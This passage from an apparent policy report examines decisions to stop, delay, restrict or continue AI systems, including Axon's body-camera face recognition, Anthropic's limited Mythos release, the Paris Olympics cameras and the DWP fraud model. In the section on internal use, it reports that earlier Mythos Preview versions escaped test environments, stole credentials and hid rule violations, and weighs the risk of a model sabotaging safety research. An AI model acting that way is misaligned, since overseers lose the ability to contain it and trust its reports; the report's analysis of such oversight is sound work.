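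The two sides settled in October 2026. Koopman (2026) reports in *Khan climbdown* that both withdrew their allegations, and that MOPAC said it had based the decision on governance, affordability and value for money. A negotiated statement is weak evidence of motive. The May letter is better evidence because it gave much the same reasons before the lawsuit, though officials who disliked the company would also have had good reason to rely on procurement rules. Khan had told the London Assembly that the law limits his grounds for excluding a supplier.

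After the contract was refused, the Met continued the project and returned to market research, the stage at which competition is easiest to arrange. In September 2026 it invited suppliers to an event about the same system and planned to send them a questionnaire in October, according to its *Unified Operational Analytics* notice. It expects the new procurement to run through early 2027, and Palantir may bid.

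### Ordinary reasons and their limits

The reasons officials in Orlando and Hackney gave could apply equally to ordinary software, such as a payroll system. Redden and colleagues seldom recorded procurement or ownership as a factor in the cancellations they studied, but purchasing judgements probably played a larger part than that suggests. In many of the cases where governments doubted a system's effectiveness, a buyer must have decided that the product wasn't worth the money.

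Ordinary purchasing rules are useful because, unlike assessments designed for AI, they apply whether or not anyone calls the product AI. They also give the finance department a reason to look for problems that an enthusiastic project team might overlook. But they don't resolve larger objections. Even if better cameras had removed Orlando's stated reason for stopping, residents would still have disagreed about whether the police should search for faces in live video at all.

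Purchasing rules can also create a public record. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, a public body that advertises a contract and then decides not to award it must publish a termination notice. *Provision of Analytics & Data Capability* (2025), a termination notice from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, states that the office decided on 14 July 2025 not to sign a contract. The title doesn't show whether the product used AI, but anyone can ask about the purchase by name and date. A plan dropped during market research, as ICE's was, would not require a termination notice.

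## Companies that held back their own systems

When a developer holds back its own system, nobody can buy it from that company, whereas a supplier turned down by one police force can still sell to another. Outsiders usually know less about these decisions, because the developer chooses the tests and owns the results, and journalists can't get them with a freedom of information request. Amsterdam spent less by dropping Smart Check, but a company that shelves its own product loses sales, possibly to a competitor.

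Companies use "holding back" for several different decisions.

| Decision | Who can use the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nobody | Google Cloud turning down a lending project |
| Delay | Nobody yet | Axon's face recognition on body cameras |
| Limited release | Selected customers | Anthropic's Mythos models |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Mythos Preview before any partner had it |

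A company has fully decided against deployment only if it refuses both to release the system and to use it internally. A delayed product may still go on sale later, and people already rely on a system that is in limited release or internal use.

### Axon and the police body camera

Axon, which makes the Taser, is the dominant US supplier of police body cameras. It had a good commercial reason to add face recognition. Cameras were getting cheaper, so the company was turning to software subscriptions. NPR's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) pointed out that the feature could bring in recurring revenue.

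In 2018 Axon set up an outside ethics board to advise it on AI products. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, policing, privacy and civil liberties. It had no power to approve or block anything. Axon chose the first members and offered each $15,000 a year, assuming two full meetings. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates it invited declined to join.

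According to the Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), Axon had answered all of the board's requests for information. In return, members signed confidentiality agreements that covered products still in development. If Axon dropped a product before launch, members could not disclose what they knew about it, although Axon encouraged them to discuss their general thinking. The public might therefore never hear of a product that Axon dropped on the board's advice.

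Face recognition was an exception because the board published its advice. The board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It argued that claims of 99% accuracy meant little without details of the lighting, distance and angle, and whether the camera was moving. It understood that the software performed poorly on body cameras, with too many false matches and too many missed ones. Error rates were also higher for people of colour, women and young people.

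The board took this evidence from outside research and Axon's answers to technical questions, and did not run a trial on body cameras. It also worked through three possible uses that it had chosen as relatively uncontroversial, and found each more complicated than expected. For example, officers might use face recognition to identify a driver who had forgotten a licence, which could save that person a trip to the police station. But the board didn't know how often this happened, so it couldn't tell whether the benefit was large enough to make the drawbacks worth discussing. Officers might also look for people on a "most wanted" list, but most open arrest warrants in the United States are for minor offences, and a wrong match could lead an officer to expect trouble when approaching an innocent person.

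Axon accepted part of the board's advice. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not commercialise face matching on its body cameras "at this time" but would continue its research, according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). The board had wanted Axon to commit not to develop any face matching products, including for the online service where police store their footage. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, so it gave up possible future income but had no product work to cancel.

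The board also gave no numbers, such as an error rate for Axon to meet. It wanted "far greater accuracy" and "something approaching parity" between groups before it would reconsider, so Axon could later decide for itself that the technology had improved enough.

### The board resigns

Axon told its AI ethics board in 2021 about Project ION, a plan to put Tasers on drones and other robots. After more than a year of discussion, the board voted 8–4 in May 2022 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only when an officer might otherwise fire a gun.

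On 2 June, shortly after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much broader plan to station armed drones, linked to constant camera surveillance, in schools and other public places. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the members. Nine members resigned four days after the announcement. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said they had always understood that they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but this time it had broken its commitment to consult them.

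Axon halted the drone plan as nine members of its ethics board resigned, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The public row seems to have stopped the plan after the vote had failed to. But the members who resigned could not use that tactic again, and Axon lost the people who knew most about its 2019 decision on face recognition. Smith defended the drone idea, saying it could save lives and deserved public discussion, and The Markup reports that Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

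### Face recognition in Edmonton

In December 2025, Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, describes Axon's 2019 decision as both "we said no" and "not yet". "Not yet" is the better description. He writes that the technology has since become significantly more accurate, but gives no error rates. He calls the trial early research and "not a launch".

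The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that about 50 officers wore cameras that compared faces with two watch lists totalling 7,065 people. The officers did not learn of any matches during their shifts, and staff at the station reviewed them later. This is much like a hospital's silent trial. It was a sensible way to count mistakes before any could affect an encounter on the street, but the software still scanned people who hadn't agreed to take part.

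Even a low rate of false matches could produce more wrong matches than right ones. Edmonton has just over a million people, so at most about 0.7% of them are on the lists. Suppose the cameras scan 10,000 residents at random, of whom 70 are listed, and the software recognises 80% of those. If it wrongly matches 1% of the others, it will produce 56 right matches and 99 wrong ones. If it wrongly matches only 0.1%, there will be about 10 wrong ones, and the share of matches that are right will rise from 36% to 85%. Police probably meet listed people more often than chance would suggest, which would make that share higher. Smith says that Axon tunes the system to make misidentification extremely unlikely, even though it then misses some people, but he doesn't say what rate of false matches would be low enough.

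It isn't clear that the technology now meets the old board's conditions. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The police tested only in daylight, so the trial couldn't show how the cameras perform at night. The board had also wanted open public debate before any police force adopted the technology. Edmonton's police commission reviewed the plan that September without objecting, but the provincial privacy regulator received the impact assessment only on the day of the announcement. The regulator warned that it had not approved the trial, and the police replied that they only had to submit the assessment, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

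Friedman said a pilot was "a great idea" but objected to the lack of transparency, and wanted Axon to disclose its evaluations. He has a strong case, since Axon would not name the supplier of its face recognition software. Biometric Update later identified the supplier as Corsight AI, and reported that a fault had stopped all matching for a week during a trial that was due to last less than a month. The police commission's chair expected a report on the results before any further action.

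Motorola Solutions, Axon's main rival, told the Associated Press that it could add face recognition to body cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it for proactive identification. It didn't rule out doing so later. If Axon starts selling the feature, Motorola will stand to lose more sales by holding back.

### Committees inside Google, Microsoft and IBM

In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google's cloud business to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known internally as Lemonaid, reviewed the idea and unanimously rejected it that October. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters story, reports that the committee's main concern was that a model would have to learn from data on past lending, and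 so might repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other groups.

The committee refused that client's deal and decided to turn down all others about creditworthiness until research on bias had caught up. It told the sales team that Google hoped to build such products one day, so the wider policy was an indefinite delay rather than a refusal. Google made both decisions at the proposal stage, without building a model, so nobody learned whether a model would have been more biased than the client's existing way of choosing borrowers.

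Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, an IBM client wanted face recognition adapted to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's ethics board, made up of about 20 department leaders, declined because it concluded that manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy. Many of the Dutch teams struggled with this step of assessing necessity, but IBM's board seems to have handled it well.

At Microsoft, a panel spent more than two years debating software that could copy a voice from a short sample. The software could restore speech to people who had lost it, but could also produce convincing fakes of politicians. Microsoft released it in February 2021 with restrictions, including a check that the person whose voice it copies has consented.

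These cases show that internal committees can turn down profitable work, but not how often they do. Reuters learned of them from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had little reason to volunteer examples of bad products they had approved. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe doubted that such committees would ever become transparent and independent. Google reports another case in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), a 2018 decision not to release a general-purpose face recognition service despite the business opportunities, but outsiders again have only the company's account of what it gave up.

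### How a safety framework controls a release

The developers of the most advanced AI models have tried to make their decisions more predictable by writing rules in advance. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such rules, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

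A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and lists the safeguards the company must have once a model reaches that threshold. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff began with a preliminary assessment and did a comprehensive one if the first could not rule out danger. They then decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and checked whether the safeguards were strong enough. In a decision process published by METR (2025), the developer also adds a safety margin to allow for uncertain measurements.

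Such a framework sets conditions for release, but it differs from the stopping rules discussed earlier because crossing a threshold normally only delays the release. The company can still sell the model once it has added the required safeguards. It also writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can change the rules.

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to rely more on published risk reports and less on fixed thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. There is a case for flexibility, because a company can't foresee every danger when it writes its thresholds. But if it can reinterpret the rules after seeing the results, outsiders have to trust its judgement, and the rules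 were supposed to reduce the need for that trust.

### Why Anthropic limited Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but said it would not make the model generally available. The main concern was hacking, because Mythos Preview could find "zero-days", flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, and work out how to exploit them.

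*Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software, it scored 0.83, up from 0.67. In another test, it turned flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser into working attacks 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6. Outside testers reported that it was the first model to complete their simulated attack on a network from start to finish.

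A perfect score on Cybench shows only that the test had become too easy. The Firefox result is more informative because the model did much better than the previous one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, which is stronger evidence than the test results.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for giving defenders a head start. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to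 the model and $125 per million it produced.

The safety framework did not require this limit. Anthropic says in the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, which quotes this passage, offers two readings: either the policy failed to stop the release of a dangerous model, or it covers different dangers and Anthropic responded sensibly to one that it didn't cover. The second reading is more charitable and fits the known facts, but on either one the decision was up to Anthropic's managers, who could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking the company's own rules.

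Anthropic had reasons beyond public safety to limit the model's release. A wave of attacks enabled by the model would have badly hurt its business, and announcing that a product is too powerful to sell is good advertising. But the company gave up sales to the general public while competitors were working on similar models, so the limit probably cost it money.

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it gave launch partners access to the model, weeks before the announcement. Anthropic treated the duty as starting no later than the announcement. The dispute is hard to settle because the policy did not define "public release". But the critic makes a good point that there is no obvious reason to count access for 40 more organisations as public and earlier access for some of the world's largest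 technology companies as private.

Anthropic has since given outsiders a larger role. On 29 April, three weeks after the announcement, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes. The Trust is an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes how these reviews work. They could make it harder for the company to understate a risk, but they don't give reviewers the power to block a release.

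### From limited release to general sale

The best-known earlier case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version, citing fears of misuse, then published larger ones in stages until the full model came out that November. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the concern was reasonable, because nobody knew what effects generating text on demand would have. He thinks the case for limiting Mythos is much stronger, because its danger was specific and Anthropic had already observed it.

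Anthropic also loosened the limits on Mythos in stages. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that Project Glasswing expanded to about 150 more organisations. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. It put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and gave Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners. The public could therefore buy a restricted model of the same class within about three months of the April announcement.

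Splitting the model in two lets Anthropic earn money from ordinary users without giving everyone a powerful hacking tool. This works only if the safeguards hold, because anyone who bypasses them has something close to Mythos 5. The safeguards must also distinguish attackers from defenders, even though both may ask the same question about the same flaw.

Export controls made Anthropic's Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and the company restored access to a group of US organisations only after the US government approved. The model's successor, Mythos 5.1, again went only to a small set of vetted organisations.

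### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's risk report on the model considers the risk that an AI system with wide access could tamper with the computers or decisions of the organisation using it, for example by altering the results of safety research. This was plausible because, according to *Overview*, earlier versions of Mythos Preview had escaped from restricted test environments, stolen passwords or other credentials, and covered up rule violations.

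Limiting a model to internal use removes some risks, such as criminals buying access to it, but leaves others. Someone could still steal the model. The developer's staff may also give it more access to sensitive systems than any customer would, and may rely on it to write the code and run the tests for its successor.

If a developer withholds a model from customers because it is too hard to control, it needs a separate reason to think its own staff can use the model safely. Restricting its best model to internal use would also let the developer keep the benefits, including faster research, while making it harder for anyone else to find the model's faults.

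## Negative findings that did not stop a system, and stopped systems that returned

Some organisations get poor or inconclusive results from an evaluation and keep using the system. This can be the right decision, because the test may have been weak, and a mediocre system can still be better than the process it replaced. But an organisation that doesn't want to stop can make the same arguments.

### Algorithmic cameras at the Paris Olympics

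In May 2023 the French parliament allowed police and transport operators to run AI software on live images from security cameras and drones at large sporting, recreational and cultural events, including the 2024 Olympics. The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. The software, which could not identify people, looked for eight types of incident, such as a person entering a closed area, and alerted an operator, who decided what to do.

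The law also set up an evaluation committee, which included legislators, academics and representatives of the services using the software. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers trials by the Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes. The results depended heavily on what the software was meant to detect.

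| Type of event | The committee's view of performance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a closed area | Broadly satisfactory | RATP, Olympics: 1,222 correct alerts, 324 false |
| Moving in the wrong direction | Broadly satisfactory | Paris police, Paralympics: 21 alerts, none false |
| Crowd density | Broadly satisfactory | Paris police, Paralympics: 401 alerts, 42 false |
| Sudden crowd movement | Uncertain | SNCF: two alerts, too few to judge |
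| Abandoned objects | Uneven | SNCF, Olympics: 270 alerts, 168 false |
| Firearms | Variable, with some improvement | Cannes: false alerts for people scratching their noses |
| Fires | Very unsatisfactory | Confusion with car lights and illuminated signs |
| A person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | Cannes: confusion of a pavement with a person |

Even correct alerts were often useless. SNCF received 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics, of which 102 were correct. Of those, 81 were for cleaning equipment, leaving 21 relevant to security, or 8% of the total. RATP received 1,569 correct alerts of all types during the Olympics and passed 14 of them to its security control room. The Paris police made one intervention that they would not have made without the software, and SNCF made seven, including three in tests before the Games. The committee called these interventions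 extremely few for the money and equipment involved.

At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required an officer to act, and didn't get to the other 11,555. Cannes later raised the alert threshold and placed its cameras better, and the results improved. Only one alert in Cannes led officers to check something in person. It was for a weapon at the Christmas market, and officers found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall.

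The committee nonetheless described the software's operational value as "limited but real", and had some good reasons. The Olympics had so many police that they would have noticed most problems without it. The software was more useful in places with too few officers to watch the whole area but enough to respond quickly, such as a large, uninhabited island near the rowing venue. RATP halved its response time after an alert. Counting interventions also leaves out alerts that allowed an operator to rule out a threat.

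The larger gap in the evidence is recall, because the operators had no good way to count the events the software missed. They could have measured this by staging incidents, for example by leaving bags in stations at random times and counting how many the software and the ordinary camera operators each found. The camera operators' count would also have given them a comparator.

### From one Olympics to 2030

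The committee said the trial was too limited to support a general verdict on AI cameras. It added that whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent was a political decision outside its remit.

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had no connection with the original bill, according to a submission to the Council by La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology. The Council objected to the choice of bill, not to how well the cameras worked, so legislators were able to revive the trial until the end of 2027 through a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

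La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that a security law has since extended the trial to 2030. The law also allows the software to be used around public buildings and other places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, for up to three months at a time, renewable while the threat lasts. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law in August 2026, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

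The government explained its reasons in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026). It wanted to test the technology more often and in more varied situations, so that the final evaluation would be more informative. The Sénat had earlier argued in a summary that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. It recommended an extension, partly because all the users had praised the technology and partly because the committee had found no harm to civil liberties.

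The argument for a more representative test is fair, because the Olympics are unlike most days in France. But testing in more places won't show how many events the software misses unless someone counts them. The amendment doesn't require that count, set a minimum precision or exclude fires and falls, although the committee had raised the possibility of dropping them. Praise from users is also weak evidence.

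The Senate's position was also less neutral than it sounds. The trial had an end date, so Parliament could have let it expire if the evidence was too weak to support any decision. Green and left-wing deputies tried to keep the 2027 end date, arguing in an Assemblée nationale sub-amendment that no evaluation had convincingly shown the cameras to be effective. Even a supporter of the previous extension, who thought the first trial had been too short, told an Assemblée committee that an experiment isn't meant to go on for ever.

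### Ten years of Dutch crime forecasts

The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) divided a neighbourhood into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted the crimes of a given type in or near the square over a recent 12-week period, and the known suspects for that type of crime who lived nearby. It used these counts to estimate the chance of another crime, and marked the riskiest squares and times on a map. Police staff combined the map with other information and recommended where to send officers.

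After early experience in Amsterdam, the police ran a national pilot with teams in Enschede, Groningen-Noord, Hoefkade and Hoorn. Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst (2017), of the Dutch Police Academy, evaluated it in *Predictive policing: lessen voor de toekomst*. They write that the police started the pilot before deciding how predictive policing should fit into their work. The police seem to have taken for granted that it should.

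The evaluation therefore concentrated on whether staff added useful information to the forecasts, whether managers turned the forecasts into instructions and whether officers followed them. This was worth studying because even an accurate forecast can't prevent crime if nobody acts on it. On crime itself, the evaluators asked only whether there were indications that made the supposed effects plausible. That is much easier than showing that CAS reduced burglaries, which would have been difficult in a pilot without randomly chosen comparison areas. The evaluation's commissioner also came from the Amsterdam police, whose information department employed the designer of CAS.

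DutchNews' *Dutch police to use data mining to predict burglary and muggings* (2017) reported in May, three months after the evaluation came out, that the police planned to introduce CAS across the country by the end of the year. It attributed the plan to the success of the trials in Amsterdam. Mali and colleagues had warned against simply relying on good results from elsewhere, because the effect of a policing strategy depends mainly on how a force carries it out. Their warning was about evaluations of predictive policing in general, but it applies just as well to a result from one Dutch city.

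In the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry, the police say the system helped them use people and resources more effectively and was justified because it provided "important information for the police". The second reason is close to circular, because the information's importance depends on whether acting on it prevented crime. According to the entry, staff also considered other sources, such as neighbourhood officers, before making recommendations. These staff could reject a forecast that made no sense locally, but they couldn't tell whether patrolling a marked square was better than patrolling somewhere else. To find out, the police could have withheld a random share of the forecasts from officers, as the German researchers did with PRECOBS.

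The police acknowledge that CAS relied on crimes people had reported, so a square with few reports might still need police attention. Checking the forecasts against later reports wouldn't reveal this, because unreported crimes would be missing from both.

The Algorithm Register still listed CAS as in use in June 2024. In December 2025 the police recorded in the entry that they had decided, after one of their regular evaluations, to phase the system out from 1 December. The withdrawal came about ten years after the start date in the register. The entry doesn't include the evaluation's findings. The forecasts may have been poor, or the police may have found a cheaper way to get similar information.

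### Flagging requests for Universal Credit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance to live on until their first payment. In 2020 the National Audit Office found that fraudsters had exploited the online service for advances, with about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in its first 18 months. The Department for Work and Pensions responded with several new controls, including a machine learning model, launched in 2021, that flags high-risk requests for a member of staff to approve or reject.

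*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports the first published figures on the model's savings. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, directly saving less than £5 million. That is at most about £1.6 million a year, or roughly £700 per rejected request. The department would not say whether this exceeds what it has spent on the model.

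The department's fairness analysis, published in July 2025, found that the model was more likely to flag applicants aged 35 and over, yet those flags were less likely to be right. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. As of April 2026, the department was still using the model.

The results by nationality are harder to interpret. The model was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but staff rejected the same share of flagged requests in both groups. In the terms used for Amsterdam's model, the two groups had the same false discovery rate but different flag rates. Suppose the model flags 10% of non-UK nationals and 5% of UK nationals, and staff reject half of the flagged requests in each group. Then 5% of all non-UK applicants go through a needless check, compared with 2.5% of UK applicants.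 The difference in flag rates might reflect a real difference in fraud, but the needless checks still burden honest applicants who have asked for money because they can't wait.

The department had enough data to fully measure the model's treatment of only one legally protected characteristic, age. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) reports that an earlier equality analysis, released under freedom of information law, found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. These warnings differ on which groups the data can cover.

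The department's first defence is that "real people always make the final call". This is a safeguard, because a flag alone can't refuse anyone an advance. But flagged requests are still delayed, and reviewers who know a request was flagged may look harder for reasons to reject it. The department could check for this by mixing randomly chosen, unflagged requests into the reviewers' queue without telling them which were which. This would also show how much fraud the model misses.

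The department also argues that the savings figure covers only part of the benefit. Its permanent secretary told MPs that its improved controls as a whole had indirectly prevented a much larger amount of fraud, and estimated losses had fallen to between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. This is good evidence for the controls as a whole but weak evidence for the model itself, which directly accounts for a small part of the savings. A spokesperson also said the model was "three times better at identifying fraud risk". If that means three times better than choosing requests at random, and 2% of requests are fraudulent, then 94 of every 100 flagged applicants would be honest.

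The department's best argument against going back to the old system, in which applicants had to attend a meeting in person, is the cost. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, so even 15-minute meetings would have taken about 350,000 hours of staff time. But the department could switch off the model and keep its other controls, which by its own figures would directly cost at most about £1.6 million a year. That seems a modest price for suspending the model during retraining, unless the model deters far more fraud than it catches. The department planned to publish an assessment of the model's effectiveness in 2026, which ought to include the cost of running the model and reviewing its flags.

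### When a stopped system comes back

A decision to stop may not last either. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) let public bodies combine data on people's work, taxes and benefits, and flagged individuals for fraud investigation. Public bodies used it only in neighbourhoods with many low-income households. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government stopped using the system, as *Predictive policing: The risks associated with risk assessment* explains.

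Currie and Spring overstate the finding when they say that the court found SyRI unlawful for targeting immigrants too heavily. In the passage quoted in OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, the court refers to a "risk" that the system could inadvertently make biased connections, for example because of somebody's immigration background. The difference affects how long the stop lasts, because a government can respond to a finding that a law has too few privacy safeguards by writing another law with more of them. Writing a new law that satisfies the court is much harder if the court has found that the whole method discriminates.

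The government proposed another law, which critics called "Super-SyRI". According to OpenGlobalRights, the bill would let government agencies and private organisations share data and analyse them with algorithms to prevent and combat serious crime. Rights groups said it went further than SyRI because it covered more data and included private parties. They made these criticisms while the bill was still before parliament, shortly after the government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal.

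The nickname is partly fair, because the bill would have allowed officials to combine data about people who weren't suspected of anything, which was a central objection to SyRI. But a power to share data isn't the same as a working model that scores poor neighbourhoods, and serious crime is a stronger reason for intruding on people's privacy than benefit errors. Whether such a law brings SyRI back depends on what data the agencies combine under it, whom they select and whether those people can find out.

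An organisation can have a legitimate reason to reconsider a system it stopped, since technology improves and a second trial can be better than the first. This was true of Axon, which has resumed testing face recognition on body cameras, and of the police in Baden-Württemberg, who restarted PRECOBS after letting the licence lapse. A return should be judged by whether the original reason for stopping still applies. For the French cameras, the Constitutional Council's objection no longer applied once Parliament chose a different bill, but the doubts about the software's usefulness remained.

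### What kept these systems going

Systems probably continue after negative findings more because they are part of everyday work than because of the money already spent on them. Amsterdam could return to its caseworkers' screening the next day, whereas local Dutch police teams around the country used CAS in their planning. There is little evidence here that past spending kept systems running. Amsterdam and Hackney both stopped after spending hundreds of thousands, and the UK department hasn't disclosed what its model cost.

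Legal authority helps to explain the Dutch police case. Gladsaxe needed special permission to launch its child welfare model, but the Dutch police based CAS on their general powers under the Police Act, so they could keep using it unless they chose to stop. France is a counterexample, because the legal authority for its cameras expired and Parliament had to restore it. Political commitment explains that case better, since some French legislators had proposed using the technology generally before the trial began.

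None of the three organisations appears to have written down what result would lead it to stop its system. An organisation can still stop without such a criterion, as Amsterdam did without a numerical threshold for bias, but the decision is then left to whoever is in charge, who may have wanted the system all along.

A stopping rule for the French trial would have needed a definition of success. If Parliament had required at least half of the alerts for each type of event to be correct, then based on RATP's results at the Olympics, use of the software would have continued for closed areas (79% correct) and ended for abandoned objects (22%). If it had required at least half to be useful to security staff, both uses would have ended, because only about 1% of the alerts of either type were useful.

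## Whether formal gates change the outcome

A formal gate might have stopped the French cameras, the Dutch crime forecasts or the UK benefit model, or at least made somebody take responsibility for keeping them. But gates take staff time and can delay good systems, so they need to do more than produce paperwork. They might change which projects go ahead, or they might only make decisions managers have already made look respectable, or record decisions that the press, the courts or politicians have forced on an organisation.

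### How a gate could change a decision

Without a gate, a project usually continues by default. The team has a budget and a plan, each month of work makes another month seem reasonable, and anyone who wants to stop has to argue with colleagues. With a gate, the team has to persuade somebody to let it continue. Ideally that person has no stake in the project and will have to answer for the decision if the system goes wrong. A gate can change the outcome even if no project is refused, because teams that expect awkward questions may drop their weakest ideas or run better tests.

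If formal gates change outcomes, then among projects with equally keen supporters, those with worse results should be stopped more often, and strict requirements should stop more projects than lenient ones. Gates should also sometimes stop projects that senior people want, as happened when London refused the Palantir contract. The police needed permission from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) for contracts above £500,000. If the threshold had been £100 million, they would probably have signed.

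### How a gate could legitimise one

A public body that uses AI has to convince politicians, courts and the public that it is acting responsibly. A completed assessment helps, whether or not it influenced the decision. An organisation that already wants the system therefore has a reason to do the assessment, but much less reason to let the findings delay or prevent deployment.

A formal gate can fail to change the outcome even when no one means to deceive. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) draws on Lauren Edelman's research into how US employers responded to anti-discrimination law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they appointed diversity officers and ran training courses. These measures often did little to reduce discrimination, but judges came to treat them as evidence of compliance, which left employers with little reason to do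 more.

Selbst expects something similar to happen when companies have to assess their own algorithms. A law on impact assessments has to give companies a lot of discretion, because only their own experts know the systems well enough to assess them. Companies will tend to use that discretion in ways that suit their business, which Selbst calls "legal managerialism". He notes that public bodies also reinterpret rules, but to fit their main mission rather than to protect profits. For example, a welfare department under pressure to cut fraud might come to read "proportionate" as "saves more than it costs".

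The best-known legal precedent, the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, is not encouraging. It set ambitious environmental goals and makes federal agencies assess the environmental effects of their projects, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the duties it created were essentially procedural. An agency can therefore publish an honest assessment that predicts serious harm and lawfully go ahead. Selbst thinks the ruling fixed the idea among American lawyers that an impact assessment is only a procedure. The assessment in the EU's AI Act likewise does not itself prevent an organisation from deploying a system when it predicts serious harm.

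Selbst reports that researchers who study social impact assessments for mines, dams and similar projects are also pessimistic. They found that the public often expects a discussion of whether a project is acceptable at all, but that in practice the assessments at best improve a project bit by bit and at worst feebly justify it.

If gates serve mainly to legitimise decisions, we would expect organisations to complete their assessments late, after committing most of the money. We would also expect vague criteria, little consequence for poor answers, and refusals mostly of projects that nobody powerful wants. The Dutch experience with FRAIA fits some of this, because several teams assessed algorithms that already existed, and it was often unclear what the conclusions were for. Political demands have also focused on getting the assessment done, and a ministry could meet them while approving every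 algorithm it assessed. Blijden and colleagues report that the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a motion in 2022 asking the government to make FRAIA compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. A second motion, in 2023, asked for an assessment of every high-risk algorithm in central government.

But late and vague assessments are weak evidence of legitimation by themselves, because inexperience produces them too. A team with no human rights lawyer may write a poor answer about fundamental rights despite a sincere effort. The published evaluations of FRAIA don't report what organisations did when an assessment turned out badly, which we would need to know to distinguish legitimation from inexperience.

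Selbst describes two aims for impact assessments. The first is to make developers think about harm early, when changes are easier, though Selbst expects companies' incentives to make this difficult in the short term. The second is to record what developers decided and why, for courts and lawmakers to use later. This can work without full compliance, because even mediocre documentation would give the public more than it has now. A formal gate that never blocks a deployment could therefore still affect what happens years later, if someone outside the organisation reads the record.

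### How outside pressure could decide

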